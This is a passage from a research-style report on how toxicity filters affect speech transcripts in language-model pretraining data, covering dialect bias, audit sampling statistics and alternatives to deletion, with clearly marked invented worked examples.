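| Only toxic removed | 2.82 |
| Only harmless removed | 2.97 |
| Both removed | 3.00 |

Ordinary filtering raises the loss by 0.20 here, to 3.00. The loss for "only toxic removed" is 2.82, so keeping the harmless segments would avoid 0.18 of that increase, and a more accurate filter would be well worth building. If the loss for "only toxic removed" were 2.97 instead, a more accurate filter would recover only 0.03. Most of the increase would then come from losing the toxic speech itself, and the developer would have to decide whether the reduction in toxicity was worth it.

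Labeling would be the hardest part. A billion words of transcript make about 13 million thirty-second segments, and the filter would flag roughly 850,000 of them at the rate in the example. A strong language model could sort these into toxic and harmless groups while people checked a sample against the audio. Segments it put in the wrong group would tend to make the two groups' effects look more alike than they are.

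The flagged segments also have to make up enough of the training data for their removal to have a measurable effect. The Common Pile's mix has too few transcripts for this. Small models trained mostly on transcripts would be more sensitive to the removal. Each corpus would need several training runs with different random starting points to show how much the results vary by chance.

Measuring only loss could leave a serious problem undetected. Welbl and colleagues proved that if an output filter lets through at least a fraction ε of any kind of text, it can raise the average loss per token on a document of n tokens by at most −ln(ε) ÷ n. Suppose a filter lets through only one in 100 million texts about actresses. The limit for a 500-token document is 18.4 ÷ 500, or about 0.04. The system would almost never write about actresses, but its loss would barely change. They warn that filtering the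 training data could hide similar effects.

The models should therefore also write continuations of harmless openings about different groups. People should judge the results, because the classifier that filtered the data would repeat its own mistakes. The developer should then give all four models the same further training and rerun the tests. Li's DPO results suggest the ranking could change, since the model that was more toxic after pretraining became the less toxic one after DPO.

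## What a model loses when conversation is removed

A toxicity filter may remove conversation more often than prose, either by mistake or because people swear more when they talk. No published experiment has trained matching models with and without the conversation that such a filter removes. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained models on one kind of text, gave them extra conversation, or detoxified them after pretraining. Nearly all of this evidence concerns written text or transcripts that people typed, so any conclusion about filtered machine transcripts is an inference.

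### How much the share of conversation changes

Suppose a corpus has a billion words. Conversation makes up 2.5 percent of it, and AAE speakers account for a tenth of the conversation. A mild filter cuts out flagged passages, removing 2 percent of the prose, 5 percent of the other conversation and 10 percent of the AAE conversation. A harsh filter drops whole recordings. It removes the same amount of prose, but 30 percent of the other conversation and 50 percent of the AAE conversation. The removal rates are invented, and the first three columns are in millions of words:

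| | Prose | Other conversation | AAE conversation | Conversation's share of corpus | AAE's share of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 975 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 2.50% | 10.0% |
| Mild filter | 955.5 | 21.4 | 2.25 | 2.41% | 9.5% |
| Harsh filter | 955.5 | 15.75 | 1.25 | 1.75% | 7.4% |

The calculation behind the fifth column is

new share = old share × (fraction of conversation kept ÷ fraction of corpus kept)

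For the mild filter, that is 2.5 percent × (0.945 ÷ 0.979), or 2.41 percent. Removing 5 percent instead of 2 percent barely changes the final share, because the share depends on what the filter keeps, and 95 percent is close to 98 percent. The harsh filter cuts AAE conversation by about half, from 0.25 to 0.13 percent of all words. Its removal rates are plausible, since dropping every flagged episode of the political podcasts described earlier would have removed 37 percent of the episodes.

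Deas and colleagues measured how C4's word list affected written web pages. They found that it cut the share of documents labeled African American English from 0.11 to 0.08 percent of the corpus, though the labels were often wrong.

Quality filters can change the share of conversation far more than the mild filter in this example. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted 200 billion tokens of web pages into 24 formats. One format was transcripts of speech, including interviews, court hearings and podcasts. They then had two widely used quality filters each select about 30 billion tokens:

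| Selection | Speech transcripts | Comment sections and forums |
|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 2.5% | 8.3% |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| DCLM filter | 5.1% | 12.4% |
| Mix tuned to two benchmarks | 0.1% | 6.2% |

Each filter kept about 15 percent of the corpus. The shares imply that FineWeb-Edu, which selects educational pages, kept about 10 percent of the transcripts, while the DCLM filter kept about 31 percent. The DCLM filter selects text that resembles a reference collection of mostly GPT-4 conversations, which may be why it kept more of the transcripts. A developer who wants to keep conversation should probably check the quality filter before the toxicity filter.

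The last row of the table comes from a different method. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on random mixes of formats, then used the results to predict the best mix for MMLU, a set of exam questions, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings. The predicted mix had almost no transcripts. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on it averaged 53.4 percent on nine benchmarks, versus 51.6 percent for one trained on the ordinary mix.

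Transcripts may still be useful, because the same model was slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text, with a perplexity of 12.5 instead of 12.1. The FineWeb-Edu filter raised the benchmark average to 54.2 percent but raised perplexity to 14.7. So a model can score better on benchmarks while getting worse at predicting the full range of text in the corpus. Neither the benchmark average nor perplexity measures how well a model handles speech.

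### Models trained on one register

The most direct comparison of registers comes from Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*. They used a program to sort English web pages by register and trained a separate model, with 1.71 billion parameters, on each of 12 categories. Another model trained on a random sample of all the pages. Every model trained on about 100 billion tokens and then took the same nine benchmarks, on which random guessing would score about 31 percent on average:

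| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pages that both instruct and inform | 46.5% |
| Random sample of all pages | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of things and people | 45.2% |
| Opinion, including reviews and sermons | 44.7% |
| How-to instructions | 44.7% |
| Narrative, including news and blogs | 44.1% |
| Information, such as wikis | 43.7% |
| Discussion forums | 43.1% |
| Spoken, such as interviews and speeches | 42.2% |
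| News only | 41.8% |
| Advertising and commercial pages | 39.3% |
| Machine-translated pages | 37.4% |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

The two conversational registers ranked in the lower half, though spoken text did slightly better than news articles. The spoken pages were probably transcripts that people had typed or edited for publication. They totaled only 32 billion tokens, so the model was trained on each one about three times. Myntti and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that this much repetition does little harm.

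Training on one register is very different from removing one, and the study didn't include a model trained on everything except speech. A second experiment comes closer. It combined registers in equal parts, adding one at a time:

| Mix | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Instructions, descriptions, opinion and the instruct-and-inform pages | 47.5% |
| The same plus narrative | 47.2% |
| The same plus discussion forums | 46.4% |
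| The same plus spoken text | 46.5% |

Myntti and colleagues report that including forums and spoken text lowered performance, but the whole drop came with the forums. Increasing spoken text from zero to one-seventh of the mix made almost no difference, even though it reduced the share of every other register. They trained each model only once, so differences this small may be due to chance.

None of the nine benchmarks requires a model to follow several speakers or reply to one. They cover science questions, general knowledge, common sense, and choosing the right ending for a passage, and one asks about social situations. Myntti and colleagues concede that the benchmarks put the lyrics model at a disadvantage because none of them measures poetic ability. They also put the spoken model at a disadvantage because they don't test conversation. These models needed very little speech to do well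 on exam-style tests, but it is unknown whether they could hold a conversation without it.

Adding the opinion register, which includes sermons, raised the average from 46.6 to 47.5 percent. The register therefore seems worth keeping, which matters for filters that flag sermons, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the sermons themselves.

### What models learn from conversation

A much smaller experiment did test conversation. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues trained a model with 135 million parameters on 10 million words of human-transcribed talk between children and their caregivers. They compared it with a model trained on a broader collection, about 30 percent of which is speech to children.

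On BLiMP, a grammar test where guessing scores 50 percent, the dialogue model got 56 percent and the broader model 72 percent. The researchers then gave both models something a caregiver had said, along with the child's real reply and a random child's remark of the same length. The dialogue model ranked the real reply higher 64 percent of the time, and the broader model 58 percent.

The dialogue model's advantage on the second test isn't surprising, because that test used the same kind of conversation the model had trained on. But a developer who looked only at the grammar test would conclude that dialogue was bad training data. A model trained on 10 million words of toddlers' conversations is weak evidence of how large models learn from adults' conversations.

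An older experiment measured how training on interviews affects the prediction of other conversations. Majumder, Li and colleagues (2020), in *INTERVIEW*, collected 105,848 transcripts from seven National Public Radio programs. They cover about 10,000 hours and 127 million words. The team took GPT-2, a small OpenAI model that had finished pretraining, and trained separate copies of it further on these interviews, on transcripts of casual phone calls, and on written dialogues imitating everyday conversation. These are the perplexities on conversations the models had not seen:

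| Further training | Phone calls | Written dialogues | Radio interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 137.2 | 57.2 | 35.2 |
| Radio interviews | 51.4 | 32.9 | 17.8 |
| Phone calls | 28.2 | 33.3 | 32.1 |
| Written dialogues | 82.7 | 11.6 | 50.1 |

A perplexity of 137 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 137 equally likely tokens each time. Training on radio interviews cut its perplexity on phone calls to 51, even though the interviews didn't include that kind of speech. It also helped with the written dialogues.

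Majumder and colleagues say that a model trained on interviews beat models trained on the other datasets by large margins on unfamiliar conversations. This is true for phone calls, but on written dialogues a model trained on about 0.3 million words of phone calls did almost as well (33.3 compared with 32.9). The phone-call model was also far better at predicting other phone calls, although the interview model was trained on roughly 400 times as many words. Part of that advantage may come from learning the phone-call transcribers' formatting. Still, the results suggest that keeping broadcast interviews can't fully make up for losing casual conversation.

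Online discussion may be an even worse substitute. DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained on 147 million Reddit threads, had a perplexity above 500 on all three collections. This could partly reflect differences in formatting, but it is a reason not to assume that forum posts can replace speech.

The experiment added conversation to a finished model and didn't remove any from pretraining. It suggests that the amount of conversation matters as well as its share of the corpus. If the corpus in the earlier calculation had a trillion words, the harsh filter would still leave 17 billion words of conversation, over a hundred times as many as the radio collection has. A model might learn ordinary conversation well from that. The risk is probably greater for dialects and kinds of talk that were already rare.

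The rest of the training mix may also matter. *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025) mentions small models that could not produce multi-turn conversations, even after further training meant to teach this. Their pretraining text combined a general collection with informational writing for children, much of it from news articles. This is very weak evidence because it is a remark about preliminary work with no matching control.

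### Detoxified models and dialect

If a toxicity filter removes AAE conversation more often than other conversation, a model may become worse at AAE in particular. The best-known evidence for this comes from Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They tested four ways of detoxifying GPT-2 after pretraining:

- DAPT trains the model further on harmless comments.
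- PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal numbers as it writes.
- GeDi combines the model's predictions with those of a smaller model trained on harmless comments.
- Output filtering keeps the least toxic of ten continuations.

All four methods used Jigsaw's labeled Civil Comments dataset. None removed anything from GPT-2's pretraining corpus, so the study doesn't measure the effect of filtering that corpus.

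Xu and colleagues measured GPT-2's perplexity on written tweets that Perspective had scored as harmless. Detoxifying the model with PPLM multiplied its perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in mainstream English and by 4.3 on tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The researchers also compared AAE tweets with mainstream versions of the same tweets. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on the AAE versions. As they increased the strength of GeDi, another detoxification method, it rose to almost 400 times as high.

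That ratio of 400 shows that the gap widens as detoxification gets stronger, not that the model writes 400 times worse. At GeDi's default strength, perplexities were nearly infinite, so Xu and colleagues used a hundredth of that strength for their main comparison.

Human ratings are a better guide to the quality of the writing. Xu and colleagues gave the models the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 mainstream ones. Three raters compared each detoxified continuation with one from ordinary GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but they usually made the writing worse, and more so after AAE prompts. Raters preferred GeDi's continuation for staying on topic half as often after AAE prompts as after mainstream ones. One AAE prompt was continued with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

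Xu and colleagues blame the biased labels in the comments. A filter trained on the same comments could pass that bias on to the model by removing text before training. In the Welbl study, filtering the corpus raised loss more on AAE tweets than on mainstream ones. The damage could be smaller for spoken AAE, which most filters keep more often than tweets or lyrics.

### Invented and recorded conversation

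Language models don't write conversation the way people talk. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) compared seven open models with human texts in five registers. The spoken texts came from the Spoken BNC2014, a collection of transcribed everyday British conversations. The researchers gave the models a description of each conversation's speakers, topic and setting, and had them write a conversation to match.

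A program then counted 67 grammatical features, such as past-tense verbs, in 600 texts from each source. Nieth and colleagues used these counts to calculate a distance that is zero when two collections have the same mix of features. Two samples of human texts from the same register were usually no more than about 0.0025 apart. Every model's texts were farther than that from the human texts in every register. Relative to this baseline, the gap was many times larger for conversation than for how-to articles.

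All seven models wrote conversations that were less personal and interactive than real ones. They used longer words, more nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "decision", and fewer past-tense verbs. They also overused constructions like "the friend with whom I went", which people rarely use in conversation. Rewording the instructions didn't change which models came closest, and none matched real conversation even when given up to three examples of it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

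The comparison can't show whether toxicity filters removed real conversation from the training data, because no two of the models differed only in how their developers had filtered it. The Qwen models came closest to recorded conversation, even though Qwen's developers are among the few who have reported using a toxicity classifier.

Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, is at least as plausible a cause. All seven models had this training, and Nieth and colleagues cite earlier work in which a version of Llama without it wrote much more like people. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) also emphasize the difference between models with and without instruction tuning.

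Instruction tuning doesn't explain everything either. Apertus was tuned on about 4 million examples and Llama 3.3 on more than 10 million, and Apertus wrote more like people than Llama 3.3 did in all four written registers, but not in conversation. Models from the same family also resembled each other, even at very different sizes, which could come from their training data, design or later training. Apertus would be a good model for studying the cause because its developers have documented both its training data and its toxicity filter. Researchers could train two small versions, one with the filter and one without, and compare their conversations before any instruction tuning.

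## Auditing the filter and deciding what to do with flagged transcripts

Nobody has published those experiments yet, but developers can find out what a filter removes from their own transcripts by having people listen to a sample of the recordings. No published audit has done this for machine transcripts from start to finish. The best template is the 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues, but it covered written web pages, so parts of the procedure below come from studies of speech and from ordinary statistics.

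### Setting the limits first

Before anyone listens to a clip, the developer should decide how much harmless speech they are willing to lose. Someone who has just learned that a filter removes 4 percent of harmless comedy can easily persuade themselves that 4 percent is fine.

The developer should cap the share of harmless speech that the filter may remove from any kind of recording or group of speakers. A second cap should limit the ratio of these shares between groups, which can be large even when every group loses little. The developer should also set a minimum share of toxic speech that the filter must catch, since a filter that flags nothing would satisfy both caps.

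### How many segments to sample

Flags are rare, so a simple random sample will contain too few flagged segments to audit. If a filter flags 3 percent of segments, 1,000 random segments will contain only about 30 flagged ones. The developer should therefore sample flagged and unflagged segments separately for each kind of recording and each dialect.

For flagged segments, the aim is to estimate what share are harmless. The number needed is

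n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the expected share and d is the margin of error. For a share of about 30 percent and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.0025, or about 320 segments. A share near 50 percent would need about 385. These numbers apply to each group for which the developer wants a separate estimate, not to the whole corpus.

Comparing false positive rates between groups takes more data, because the rates are small. The earlier figure of about 2,300 harmless segments per group, for an 80 percent chance of telling rates of 1 and 2 percent apart, comes from

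n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ 0.01²

In most recordings nearly every segment is harmless, so the developer can run the filter on random segments from both groups and have people listen to only the few dozen it flags instead of all 4,600. Scoring every segment in the corpus is even better. The false positive rate is then roughly the share of segments flagged multiplied by the share of flags that are wrong.

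Checking unflagged segments shows what the filter misses. If people listen to 300 of them and hear nothing toxic, the true share of toxic segments is probably below 1 percent, but that could still leave nearly 20,000 in a set of two million.

### Why one talkative host counts for less

All these formulas assume independent segments. A host who greets every guest with "you old bastard" might set off the filter in fifty segments, but those fifty segments describe the habits of one person. A standard correction is

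effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of segments per speaker and r is the correlation between segments from the same speaker. Suppose r is 0.05, which is a guess. With 50 segments from each of 46 speakers, the 2,300 segments are worth only about 670 independent ones. With five segments from each of 460 speakers, they are worth about 1,920.

If the developer already has an uneven sample, they can calculate margins of error by repeatedly drawing whole speakers or shows at random instead of single segments. Stranisci and colleagues did this with whole web pages when they measured how well their systems agreed. But they treated every sentence as independent when they calculated margins of error for how often each system flagged mentions of different groups. This may matter for one of their most striking results, that the C4 word list flagged 99.3 percent of sentences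 mentioning Central America. A few spam pages that repeat the same sentences could easily produce such a high rate.

### Listening to the clips

*On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* describes the most detailed procedure for judging speech. Its annotators first tested the guidelines on 20 clips, which they later discarded, and revised the guidelines as hard cases came up. They spent 30 to 45 seconds on each clip, but the clips were at most 8 seconds long. A thirty-second segment with a minute of context on each side would take about three minutes, so one listener would need about 16 hours for 320 segments.

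Bell and colleagues discouraged annotators from making assumptions about who was speaking, so reclaimed slurs usually got the label "cannot say". This instruction is worth changing in an audit for dialect bias, where it would leave out some of the most important cases. Listeners should use what they can hear, and at least some of them should speak the dialect.

Reviewers should not see the filter's score or a machine's verdict before judging a clip. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a study of programmers' written discussions, two annotators reviewed 1,874 conversations alongside a language model's label and explanation. They changed only 169 of the labels, or 9 percent. The model may have been right about the rest, but people also tend to defer to an answer that comes with an explanation.

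### What the 2026 audit asked

Besides the four filters, Stranisci and colleagues tested three guard models. For each of the 500 sentences in the manual check, they asked the two linguistics students three questions:

1. Would you remove this?
2. What harm could follow from keeping it?
3. What harm could follow from removing it?

The students would have kept 91.3 percent of what the guard models flagged and 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information (76 sentences), followed by political viewpoints (54). They kept 16 sentences because they were first-person testimony, which would presumably be a much more common reason with interviews.

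These questions suit pretraining data better than a toxicity label does. A listener could reasonably call a witness's account of a beating toxic and still want a model to learn from it. But the questions leave a lot to personal judgment. The students marked some sentences for removal because they treated sex workers as commodities, but recommended keeping an advertisement for "professional, attractive" call girls so that sex workers would remain visible. A developer would need to settle such cases in written guidelines.

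The students agreed on 85 percent of their answers. Because both wanted to keep most sentences, they would have agreed on about 72 percent by chance, so their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Two people are also too few to represent the groups mentioned in the sentences.

Oversampling disagreements between systems, as this audit did, is a good way to find hard cases, but the raw percentages then don't describe the corpus, so the developer has to weight the results. Suppose an audit uses two filters, with these invented counts:

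| Flagged by | Share of all flags | Clips judged | Judged harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both filters | 80% | 100 | 20 |
| Only one filter | 20% | 400 | 360 |

In the sample, 380 of 500 flagged clips (76 percent) are harmless. Across the whole corpus, the share is 0.8 × 20 percent + 0.2 × 90 percent, or 34 percent.

The choice of denominator can also mislead. Stranisci and colleagues report that the C4 word list flagged 77 percent of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. Every sentence in that comparison had set off at least one of the four filters, so the figures partly reflect which filter did the flagging and don't measure how much of all writing about transgender people the list would remove. An audit of podcasts should use all of a group's harmless segments as the denominator.

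### Alternatives to deletion

If a filter fails the audit, the developer can change how it flags text, or change what happens to the text it flags:

| Treatment | How it works | Evidence from | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | Each kind of recording has its own cutoff | Machine transcripts, indirectly | Labeled clips of each kind | Quoted and real insults may score the same |
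| Retraining | The classifier learns from labeled transcripts | Mostly human transcripts | Thousands of labels | It copies the labelers' mistakes |
| Second check | A language model rereads flagged segments | Written text | Computing time | It can't recover what the first filter missed |
| Audio-aware classifier | The classifier receives the sound | Short clips of speech | Processing the audio | It may react to tone that the transcript lacks |
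| Token-level filtering | The model skips only the flagged words | Written medical text | A score for every token | Small labeling errors weaken it |
| Labeling | The text stays, with a tag or comment | Web pages | Extra training text | The model may learn to avoid a wrongly tagged topic |
| Rewriting | A language model rewords the text | Written hate speech, web pages | Generating new text | It replaces real speech with invented speech |

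#### Changing what gets flagged

Separate thresholds are the easiest to try. *Apertus* describes a simple version for web pages that removes the highest-scoring 5 percent in each language. This stops the filter from removing far more of one language than another, but it treats every language as equally toxic. Applied to types of recording, the rule would delete 5 percent of chemistry lectures even if none were toxic. A better approach would be to use labeled clips to set each threshold, so that the filter removes no more harmless speech from each type of recording than the developer allows.

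Retraining the classifier can help when no threshold would, because it can change which segments score high. In experiments with DeToxy, a classifier trained on labeled speech transcripts handled harmless trigger words much better than one trained on online comments. Flagged clips that listeners judged harmless are good training examples, but the developer then needs new clips for testing.

The new classifier doesn't have to be large. In Rathi and Radford's work on medical text, a pair of small models with 122 million parameters in total scored an F1 of 0.88, against 0.81 for a general-purpose model about three times the size. The pair was pretrained on educational web pages similar to those it would classify. Adding many medical papers to the pretraining data made almost no difference, so a toxicity classifier may not need to start from a model trained on transcripts.

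#### Asking a language model for a second opinion

A second check uses the filter, which needs little compute, to find suspicious segments and a language model to judge them. *Deep Ignorance*, which concerns dangerous biological knowledge, shows how many more documents this approach could keep. A word list alone removed 9.36 percent of the documents in the last stage of training. When a second classifier reviewed the flagged documents, the share removed fell to 4.96 percent.

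A developer worried about false positives should send every flagged segment to the language model for a second look, because harmless quotations can score very high. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing data for later training, accepts any text that Detoxify scores below 0.1, rejects any text above 0.5, and sends only the text in between to a language model. That saves computing time, but it would delete the union organizer's story about his foreman, which scored 0.62, without a second look.

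An off-the-shelf guard model may be a poor choice for the job. In the 2026 audit, Llama Guard labeled some sentences "unsafe" that no filter had flagged, and about 69 percent of those verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy. The guard models also disagreed with each other. A general language model with instructions about quotation and testimony is more promising, because such instructions worked well for GPT-4 on written replies to hate speech.

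Language models can also label toxic text as non-toxic. In the GitHub study, 155 of the 169 corrections changed a label from non-toxic to toxic. That ratio may not hold in general, because an automatic check had picked out those conversations as doubtful. An audit should still count the toxic segments that the second check lets through as well as the harmless ones it restores.

#### Using the sound

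The developer could also run the original audio through a classifier. *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment* (Liu, Nandwana and colleagues, 2024) describes one that the gaming company Roblox built for voice chat. It needs no transcript after training. Training the English version on about 4,080 hours of speech took roughly 15 hours on eight GPUs.

Its accuracy varied greatly by type of toxicity. The measure here is average precision, which summarizes precision across all possible thresholds. A classifier that guessed at random would score about as high as the share of toxic clips, so the last column gives a rough baseline, calculated from hours of audio:

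| Type | Average precision | Share of test audio |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 95% | 64% |
| Racism | 77% | 11% |
| Bullying | 41% | 15% |
| Dating and sexual talk | 38% | 12% |

The classifier was best at detecting profanity, which is already visible in a transcript. It was much weaker on bullying, where one might expect tone of voice to help. More than 70 percent of the test audio contained a violation, so the classifier's precision would be much lower on podcasts, where violations are rarer.

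Using the audio classifier to correct a text filter poses a further problem, because Liu and colleagues produced its training labels by transcribing the speech and running a text classifier on the transcripts. If that text classifier mistakes friendly swearing for abuse, the audio classifier learns the same mistake. To correct a text filter, a developer needs an audio classifier trained on labels from people who listened to the speech.

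#### Filtering single tokens

Token-level filtering can keep most of a flagged segment. One version, called loss masking, leaves unwanted tokens in the model's context but doesn't train the model to predict them. The other replaces those tokens with a marker, so the model never reads them. Rathi and Radford filtered between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens, and token-level filtering worked better than filtering whole documents across that range.

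Token-level filtering may not require labels for single words. A token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents worked only slightly worse than one trained on token labels, so the segment labels that listeners produce in an audit may be enough for training.

But when the researchers randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering considerably less effective. Their remedy was to lower the threshold, remove more text, and rely on a large model to learn what it needs from the rest. Applying that remedy to toxicity in speech would over-filter the data.

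Another of their findings probably doesn't carry over either. Models trained on data without medical tokens later learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as an unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary questions more often. Rathi and Radford suspect that the models were distinguishing words they had trained on from words they hadn't. That distinction wouldn't help a model recognize insults made of ordinary words.

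#### Labeling text instead of deleting it

*Safety Pretraining* provides the best comparison between deletion and its alternatives, using written web pages. The measure is the share of attempts to get harmful answers that succeeded, after the model had gone through some unrelated training on math problems:

| Pretraining data | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
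| Safest text plus rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same plus warning tags | About 8% |

Training on only the safest text made the model slightly easier to attack than training on unfiltered text. However, that filter was unusually strict, and the test measured compliance with harmful requests, not rudeness. The tags had a large additional effect, but only when they were present during pretraining. When they were added later in training, attacks still succeeded about 30 percent of the time.

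The tag is a special token inserted at random places in unsafe text, and never in text the classifier considers safe. The model can then avoid continuations that make the tag likely. If a biased filter wrongly tags hundreds of podcasts hosted by gay people, the podcasts stay in the training data, but the model may learn to avoid writing about gay people.

A newer method may be more forgiving of classifier errors. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) used a language model to write short first-person comments on documents, based on a list of values, and inserted them into the text. The model commented on every document that the *Safety Pretraining* classifier flagged as harmful, and on an equal amount of harmless text. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added only about 0.55 percent to the training data.

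The experiments used models with 3 billion parameters, including one that learned nothing from the harmful documents. All the models trained with comments resisted attacks better than both the filtered and the unfiltered model, and they mostly kept their general abilities. Harmless documents get comments too, so a false positive does very little harm. If a sermon is wrongly flagged, the language model can read it and write a suitable comment.

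The comment's writer could still misjudge a speaker in a transcript, because the comment goes in at a random point and the writer sees only the text before it. If the comment comes right after the foreman's insult in the organizer's interview, the writer might condemn the organizer, who hasn't yet explained what he thought of the insult. Placing comments only at the end of a story or a speaker's turn would reduce that risk.

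Arnett and colleagues propose choosing a treatment for each text based on the sum of Celadon's five scores, which run from 0 to 3 each. Low totals need no treatment, totals of 4 to 6 (or a low total that includes a score of 3) get a content warning, and totals of 7 or more go to a language model for rewriting. Matching the treatment to the severity is sensible, but the sum also depends on how many kinds of toxicity a text contains. A tirade that openly promotes racial hatred and calls for violence could score 6 and stay in the corpus with a warning, while milder prejudice against four groups could score 8 and be rewritten. The team did not train a model to test the scheme.

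#### Rewriting

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, had a language model rewrite hateful statements while a second, small model trained on hateful text helped it avoid toxic words. The system produced several versions of each statement and picked the one with the highest value of

λ × (1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) × similarity

where Detoxify supplies the toxicity score, similarity measures how close the meaning is to the original, and λ sets the balance. After further training on the rewritten statements, the share of openings for which GPT-2 XL wrote at least one toxic continuation fell from 42 to 18 percent. Detoxify also measured that result, so some of the improvement may come from learning to please Detoxify.

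Under the formula, rewriting a false positive could remove harmless information. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a guest says, "I came out as gay at forty." With invented scores, the original might have a toxicity of 0.6 and a similarity of 1, for a total of 0.7. The rewrite "I changed my life at forty" might have a toxicity of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.8, for a total of 0.875. The system would choose the rewrite, which no longer mentions that the guest is gay.

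Other approaches, such as *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), ask a general language model to do the rewriting. The results can differ greatly from the source. In one example from *Safety Pretraining*, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes an imaginary conversation in which a child asks a parent about the picture. The published excerpt omits both the city and the year. Rewriting this loose is unsuitable if a developer wants transcripts because they contain real conversation.

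Some text can't be rewritten. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini refused to rephrase some toxic posts even after the researchers tried a second prompt, so they removed those posts. Newer models may refuse less often, but a statement that is only an insult has no harmless version with the same meaning.

### A worked decision

Suppose a developer has 20,000 hours of podcasts, which make 2.4 million thirty-second segments. Everything in this example is invented. Before the audit, the developer sets these limits:

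- No kind of recording or dialect group may lose more than 1 percent of its harmless speech.
- In the same kind of recording, no dialect group may lose more than 1.5 times as large a share as another.
- The filter must catch at least 40 percent of toxic speech.

The filter flags 74,000 segments. Two people listen to 320 flagged segments from each row of this table, taking no more than a few from any one show:

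| Recordings | All segments | Flagged | Flags judged harmless | Harmless speech lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lectures | 800,000 | 8,000 | 90% | 0.9% |
| Interviews, AAE speakers | 100,000 | 4,000 | 90% | 3.6% |
| Interviews, other speakers | 700,000 | 14,000 | 80% | 1.6% |
| True crime | 400,000 | 16,000 | 85% | 3.4% |
| Comedy | 400,000 | 32,000 | 50% | 4.2% |

In total, about 51,600 of the flagged segments are harmless and 22,400 are toxic. The listeners also check 1,200 random unflagged segments and find six toxic ones. That suggests the filter missed about 11,600 toxic segments, though the true number could be from 4,000 to 25,000. By that estimate, the filter catches roughly 66 percent of toxic segments.

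The filter fails because only the lectures stay within the 1 percent limit and because AAE speakers lose 2.25 times as large a share of their interviews as other speakers do.

The developer first tries raising the thresholds, using the clips people have already labeled. Every row can meet the 1 percent limit, but the filter then catches only 12,800 toxic segments, about 38 percent, which is just under the minimum. It misses so many because many of the harmless jokes score as high as the real abuse.

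Next, the developer gives each flagged segment to a language model, with a minute of transcript on either side and instructions to clear quotations, testimony and friendly swearing. On the labeled clips, the model still flags 90 percent of the toxic segments, and it clears most of the harmless ones:

| Recordings | Harmless speech lost, filter alone | With second check |
|---|---|---|
| Lectures | 0.9% | 0.1% |
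| Interviews, AAE speakers | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Interviews, other speakers | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| True crime | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Comedy | 4.2% | 0.8% |

All the rows now meet the first limit. The filter catches about 59 percent of toxic speech, and at least 42 percent even if it missed as many segments as the audit allows. But the ratio between the two groups of interviews is still 2.25, which an average over the whole corpus would not have shown.

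The listeners' notes show that many of the remaining mistakes involve reclaimed slurs and phrases such as "his ass", meaning "him". The developer adds examples of these to the instructions and tests the revised instructions on 320 new clips of AAE speakers, since the old clips were used to choose the examples. The loss falls to 0.45 percent, about 1.1 times the rate for other speakers. With samples of this size, the true ratio could still be as high as 1.6, so the developer should have people listen to more interviews before treating the second limit as met.

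If the result holds, the second check saves about 42,500 harmless segments, or 355 hours of speech, but lets about 19 hours of toxic speech back in. Checking all 74,000 segments would take about half a day on one GPU, based on the speed Arnett and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 and allowing for the extra context. The audit would take far longer, since each person would need about 140 hours to listen to the original 2,800 clips.

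About 29,000 segments remain flagged, and nearly a third of them are harmless. The developer applies loss masking to the flagged segments instead of deleting them. The evidence for loss masking here comes only from medical text, and it works only if the developer controls the training. If they plan to publish the transcripts for others to use, they could replace each flagged segment with a marker and offer the original text separately.
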